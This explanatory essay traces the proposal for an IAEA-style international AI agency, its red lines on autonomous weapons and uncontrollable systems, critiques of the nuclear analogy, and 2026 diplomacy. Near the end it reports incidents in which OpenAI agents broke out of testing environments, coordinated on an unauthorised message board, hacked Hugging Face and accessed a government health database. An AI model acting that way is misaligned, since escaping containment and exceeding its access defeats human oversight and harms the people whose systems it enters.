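Safeguards are largely a form of bookkeeping in which a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to check the declaration by taking measurements. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. By June 2025, 144 states had brought into force an additional protocol with the agency, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

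If inspectors found a violation, the agency's board would tell the state to correct it and report the matter to the Security Council. The board could also cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied. It could not send troops or impose sanctions on the state's wider economy.

### The bargain

Chesterman borrows three things from this history: a bargain that gives states a reason to join, a limited set of tasks, and a way of governing the organisation.

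In an excerpt from the book published in Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, Chesterman describes a bargain in which countries such as the United States and China would share some of their AI technology with the rest of the world. In exchange, states would promise to guard against a superintelligence that nobody could control and not to build lethal autonomous weapons. States with little AI of their own would get its benefits sooner, while the attraction for the leading states is less immediate. The nuclear powers of the 1950s knew that their monopoly would not last, and Chesterman thinks the states with the best autonomous weapons may likewise come to fear a world in which everyone has them.

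Chesterman does not specify what technology the leaders in AI would share. It could be computer chips, trained models, or only permission to use a model that stays on its owner's servers. The choice matters because the IAEA's board can punish a state by stopping supplies. A government could cut off access to a server in the same way, but it could not take back a model the recipient had already copied. Eisenhower's offer was much more definite, because he named the materials and proposed a place to keep them.

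Another difference from the nuclear bargain is that the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their bombs, whereas Chesterman thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is attainable only if it applies to all sides. That would be fairer, but the states whose consent is hardest to get would have to give up more. He calls the privileges of the powerful one of the trickiest parts of designing an international institution, and he points to smallpox as a possible precedent. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories destroyed all known stocks of the virus except those in the United States and Russia. The official reason was that these two had the most secure storage, though unofficially everyone was deferring to Cold War politics. Chesterman doesn't say what the equivalent concession would be for AI.

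### What the agency could do

The main red line is against turning AI into a weapon. Chesterman defines this line both narrowly and broadly, and the narrow version prohibits lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control". He argues that states could give up weapons that might help them win. They have already given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons, he says, because they knew that their opponents were under the same limits.

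The broad version of the red line prohibits systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. In 2021, Chesterman saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable sentient AI, though he noted that computer viruses had often escaped their makers' control. He thought states would realistically accept no more than the principle of human control and regular reviews of whether progress towards general AI called for limits on research. This leaves a government that wants to obey the red line without a test for when a system has become too dangerous to continue training.

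Another red line would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that investigators could not trace to a legal person, such as a company, that owned, operated or made it. Chesterman compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft, and the European Union already requires high-frequency trading algorithms to identify themselves. He considers public registers, such as those that Helsinki and Amsterdam opened in 2020 for the AI systems they use, but finds them unworkable for AI in general because they might have to list every computer program. Instead, a system could announce what it is, or carry a digital signature in its code that would be illegal to remove. Such a rule would help most with careless developers, because someone who releases a harmful program on purpose would remove the signature first. Chesterman admits that sophisticated actors could get around any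 such regime.

The agency's remaining tasks would support the red lines. It could issue safety standards that give priority to human control and transparency. These wouldn't be binding, but neither are the IAEA's safety standards, which governments rely on when they write their own laws. The IAIA could also act as a clearinghouse for information about AI systems that nobody admits to owning, much as the IAEA has kept a database on nuclear trafficking since 1995. In an emergency, states could notify the agency of a threat that might cross borders, and it could coordinate their response.

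Chesterman's article gives the agency no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory or data centre, and it does not require states to declare which systems they are building. He writes of a "graduated approach to enforcement" but does not say what the steps would be. The IAIA he proposed in 2021 therefore has more in common with the agency in Eisenhower's speech than with the IAEA as it now works. The lack of inspection is a serious omission because the bargain consists of promises. A state that had stopped developing autonomous weapons could not prove it through the agency, and its rivals would have little reason to stop too.

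### Who would run it

Chesterman considers most international organisations weak by design because their members keep the power and leave only the management to a secretariat. The IAEA is unusual because a board made up of some of its members has continuing control. The board meets about five times a year, appoints the agency's head and judges whether states are complying. The IAEA statute reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and fills most of the other seats by regional election. Each board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

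Chesterman credits this arrangement with making the IAEA more effective, and offers it as a lesson for the IAIA. He also wants the new agency to be an expert body in which companies, academics and activists have some role, though its authority would come from states. He does not say which states would sit on its board or whether the leaders in AI would have reserved seats. He does not imagine a large organisation. When he wrote, the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million, and was less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department.

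Like the IAEA, the proposed agency would depend on the Security Council for coercion. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace, and it has drawn on the IAEA's expertise in dealing with Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Chesterman thinks an AI emergency could be grave enough for the Council to act.

Below that level, nearly everything depends on national governments. Legislatures can ban things, but they are slow. Regulators are quicker, but they struggle to match the expertise of the companies they oversee. Courts have to wait for someone to sue, and by the time the last appeal ends the technology may be obsolete. Chesterman proposes that each state appoint an independent AI ombudsperson to deal with the harms that these institutions miss.

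The ombudsperson could take complaints and open inquiries without waiting for one. The official would need the power to demand cooperation, see documents, including privileged ones, and publish the results. The recommendations would not be binding, but Chesterman thinks a legislature that rejects one should have to give its reasons. Much of the work might be sending people to the right department. An existing ombudsperson or data protection authority could take on the role, though he would prefer a dedicated office because the subject takes so long to learn. This proposal is more practical than the IAIA because a country could adopt it without waiting for others. More than 120 countries already have some kind of ombudsperson institution.

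### An emergency of unknown origin

Suppose that every state has joined the IAIA and accepted its red lines, and that hospital computers begin to fail in Kenya, Chile and Portugal. Engineers find the same AI program in all of them, copying itself from one network to the next, and nobody knows who made it.

The state where the program originated would probably have the duty to notify. Chesterman models this duty on a treaty that states adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which the Soviet Union had at first kept quiet about. The treaty requires a state to report a nuclear accident within its jurisdiction or control if the radioactive release could affect the safety of other states. In the hospital case, the state of origin might not know that the program came from its territory. Chesterman acknowledges that a state that did know might say nothing and hope nobody found out.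 Kenya, Chile and Portugal could raise the alarm themselves, and the agency would pass on the warning and help coordinate a response.

Investigators would then have to trace the program, which may be quick if it still carries a digital signature. If it doesn't, they would have to work out its origin from its code and the route it took. Chesterman says the scheme would need this forensic capability, but he admits that the task is "challenging — perhaps impossible" and does not say who would do it. The agency's role is to gather and share information, so national cybersecurity agencies would presumably do most of the tracing.

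Suppose the program is traced to a software company in a fourth country. That country's government can order the company to help shut the program down, and can prosecute the company if it has broken the law. The hospitals can sue. The IAIA can't give the company orders, and Chesterman doesn't give the agency any power to penalize a government that refuses to act. The victims' next step would be to go to the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. If the company were American or Chinese, as the makers of the most capable systems generally are, its government could block any sanctions.

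Whether the state owed compensation would depend on who had been running the program. If a government department ran it, the state would be responsible even if the program had gone beyond its instructions. If a private company ran it, the state would be responsible only if the state itself had failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring the rule on traceability. Under a treaty like the one on satellites, victims would not have to argue about who ran the program or whether the state had taken care, but they would still need to know which state to claim against.

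If the tracing fails, there is nobody to prosecute, sue or sanction. The three countries would have to clean up their own networks with whatever information the agency had collected. Even a successful trace might come too late, because the company may be unable to recall a program already running on thousands of other people's machines.

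## Whether the nuclear model fits AI, and how the proposal changed

Many critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because software is easy to copy and hard to recall. Chesterman accepts much of this criticism. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay first circulated in May 2025, he describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific materials found in only some places, whereas "AI" is a loose term for something with a very wide range of uses. He also expects that weaponised AI, unlike atomic bombs, will be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide.

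### Counting chips instead of uranium

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. They explain that nuclear weapons require materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of these. AI is mostly software, and developers increasingly publish it for anyone to download.

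The best reply is that the most capable systems need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90 per cent of specialised chips. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks this supply chain would be much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Brundage imagines inspectors who know where the biggest data centres are. They would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had carried out a trained model on a thumb drive, and they would audit the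 systems against safety standards.

Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but Brundage acknowledges that the largest hundred would be much harder and the largest thousand harder still. Inspectors might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Nuclear negotiators worry about "breakout time", the time a state needs to get a bomb once it has decided to build one. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. Brundage thinks the equivalent time for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or even seconds, though nobody knows.

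Counting chips would therefore help enforce one of Chesterman's red lines, the ban on systems that nobody can control, as long as building them takes enormous computing power. It would do little about autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a drone can run on a small chip inside it. Counting chips also requires inspectors, whom the 2021 proposal did not include, so the best defence of the nuclear model supports a stronger agency than the one Chesterman designed.

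### Inspectors cannot make a state comply

Inspectors can find a violation without being able to stop it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes how Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's secret nuclear programme. The IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the Security Council, which turned to sanctions. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, which badly weakened the deal. Brundage, writing in 2025 while Iran was being bombed, pointed out that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to verify than large-scale enrichment.

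Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to a member state at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 the organisation suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the organisation did not open an official investigation.

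Wasil nevertheless thinks verification is worth having, because it gives governments facts they can trust when they argue about what to do. He also thinks an agreement on AI need not be permanent. It might last 10, 30 or 50 years, which researchers could use to learn how to control advanced systems. Even Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They credit the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it discovered, though not North Korea's.

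But the IAEA built that record mainly by inspecting states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, which have the leading developers and vetoes in the Security Council. Of Wasil's three cases, Russia is therefore a closer precedent than Iran.

### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and considers this better suited to AI than a single agency. It lists four jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. Each job needs a different group of countries. Every country could take part in a scientific panel, but rich democracies are unlikely to agree with China and Russia on standards for surveillance tools. Afina and Lewis also look beyond the nuclear field, suggesting that AI products be released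 in stages, much as American regulators handle drugs. They favour an international agency, but one that resembles the climate panel or the International Telecommunication Union.

This criticism only partly applies to Chesterman's 2021 plan, because it already left most standards to industry and most enforcement to states. But he deliberately combined two of the four jobs, since access to technology was the reward for accepting the red lines. If one body shared the technology and another policed its use, states could take the technology and ignore the red lines.

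The Carnegie paper raises a more serious problem for this exchange. Both Cold War superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so countries that wanted nuclear energy had no other supplier and had to accept strict conditions. But if Western countries set strict conditions for AI, recipients can turn to China. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July.

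The Carnegie paper acknowledges that a regime complex has drawbacks of its own. Institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments can choose the most convenient one. In an emergency like the hospital failures described earlier, the victims would first have to work out which institution to contact.

### No Hiroshima

When Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, his audience knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman suggests in *Silicon Sovereigns* that this may be the biggest difference from AI, which has provided no comparably visceral evidence of harm. In 2023, Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. They thought fear of catastrophe was distracting people from harms already happening, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

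But agreement came slowly after Hiroshima. The first American plan for international control failed within about a year of the bombing. The IAEA was created twelve years after it, and the treaty that made safeguards compulsory for most states came after twenty-three. The Carnegie paper attributes the superpowers' eventual restraint to mutually assured destruction, the knowledge that neither could survive a nuclear war. If that is right, governments may need a sense of shared vulnerability more than a single shock.

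The evidence on AI has also changed since 2023. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident that the UN's scientific panel on AI later described. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

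Loss of control is therefore no longer just a hypothetical risk, but these incidents were far less serious than the bombing of Hiroshima. Chesterman fears that institutions that might have prevented the first true AI emergency may be set up too late to prevent even the second.

### From endorsement to silence

The idea of an agency had its most prominent support in 2023. That spring, the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for work on superintelligence. This international authority would be able to inspect and audit any company or government whose AI passed a certain level of capability, and to restrict dangerous deployments. It would be much more powerful than the agency Chesterman proposed. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie paper found that the search for a single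 institution had faded.

Chesterman disclosed in the working-paper version of *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that he was principal researcher for the UN's AI Advisory Body when it drafted its final report. The report, published in September 2024, recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small UN office. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but it left open a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

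The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They did not mention an agency in it and asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI. Chesterman concluded in *Silicon Sovereigns* that there was "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA.

Chesterman also saw a structural obstacle: bodies like the UN are often unwilling to let companies participate directly, but companies build most of the important systems. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford University was tracking. The 2021 bargain was a deal between states, and he now thought the most important divide might be between the public and private sectors. This weakens the bargain, because governments cannot easily promise to share technology they do not own.

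The American position then hardened. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios totally rejecting global governance of AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the same summit, Altman said that the world might need something like an IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

### The agency proposed in 2026

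Chesterman returned to the idea in July 2026 with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had also worked with the UN Advisory Body. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with the same name as in 2021 but a very different design.

| | 2021 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Uphold a few global red lines | Gather evidence, support common standards and help governments regulate |
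| Prohibitions | Weapons without meaningful human control, uncontrollable systems and untraceable systems | None named |
| Standards | Non-binding safety standards, with industry writing most of the rest | Common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring |
| Emergencies | States notify the agency, which coordinates a response | A trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks |
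| Access to AI | Leading states share technology in return for promises of restraint | Wider sharing of benefits, with no promises attached |
| Enforcement | National governments, and the Security Council in a grave emergency | None described |
| Founding members | A bargain involving states such as the United States and China | A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies |

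The biggest loss is the bargain, under which states would receive help in return for accepting limits. States with little AI would now receive help because Chesterman and Hall think it unfair for a few countries to capture the benefits. The red lines are also gone, including the ban on autonomous weapons that was the agency's main purpose. Chesterman and Hall were writing a short newspaper article and may have left some of this for the blueprint. Still, the tasks they list would suit a nuclear watchdog less well than the kind of scientific and standards body Afina and Lewis wanted.

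They also say that the agency would not license every model. This takes no power away from the agency proposed in 2021, which could not license models either, and it leaves room to license a few especially dangerous models later.

The new design improves on the old one by paying more attention to testing. The 2021 plan prohibited uncontrollable systems but included no way to tell when a system had become too dangerous. Chesterman and Hall would build on an existing network of national AI institutes that is developing shared methods of measurement and evaluation. Those methods could eventually provide such a test.

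The other major change is that the agency could start without the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall think both will eventually be indispensable but should not be able to delay its start. They would begin with countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The Carnegie paper describes an encouraging precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its blacklist hurts countries outside the group because banks become wary of doing business there. But its founders included the United States, which has the world's most important financial market. A coalition without the United States or China could test the models that companies release, but it would need the companies' cooperation to find out what they were training.

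### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

Chesterman and Hall published their article on the day the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines the co-chairs' summary, which listed four areas of emerging agreement. An international AI agency was not among them. The four areas were that AI holds promise for development but carries risks; that countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

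The countries' own statements had even less in common. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all stressed them. Countries also said very little about where they could deal with risks to peace and security. According to the article, universal access to AI was the one recurring theme on which governments might make commitments. Governments in Geneva therefore showed strong demand for the technology that the 2021 bargain offered, but little willingness to accept limits in return. They will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the new co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priorities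 at that meeting.

Altman had made a rival proposal a few days before Geneva. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to countries and companies that follow the rules. Chesterman and Hall objected that Altman did not mention the UN. They thought AI companies should be heard but should not decide how humanity is governed. Yet his forum is closer to the original bargain than their agency, because it makes access conditional on following the rules. Its weakness is that China is unlikely to accept rules from a US-led body.

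In July 2025, China called for a world AI organisation. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang suggests a design for it in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). States would first sign a general treaty and add detailed obligations later, as the nuclear system did with its additional protocols. The body would monitor compliance and run a fund for technology transfer. Huang would leave military AI to separate treaties, so this design also lacks a ban on autonomous weapons.

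Direct talks between the United States and China have produced more than the UN has, but only on narrow points. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. In September they reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about such incidents. But Kratsios told the Security Council that month that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

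At the same Council meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with prohibitions that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted systems for evaluation and verification. His proposals included two of the things the 2021 bargain needed, a red line that would require little sacrifice from the leading states and a way for those states to check on each other. Governments had agreed to neither by December.

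The incident channel between the United States and China is still useful because both countries benefit from early warning, even if they do not trust each other. It does part of the emergency work that Chesterman gave his proposed agency in 2021, but only for the two countries that set it up. If hospital computers failed in Kenya, Chile and Portugal, their governments would depend on Washington or Beijing to share what it knew.
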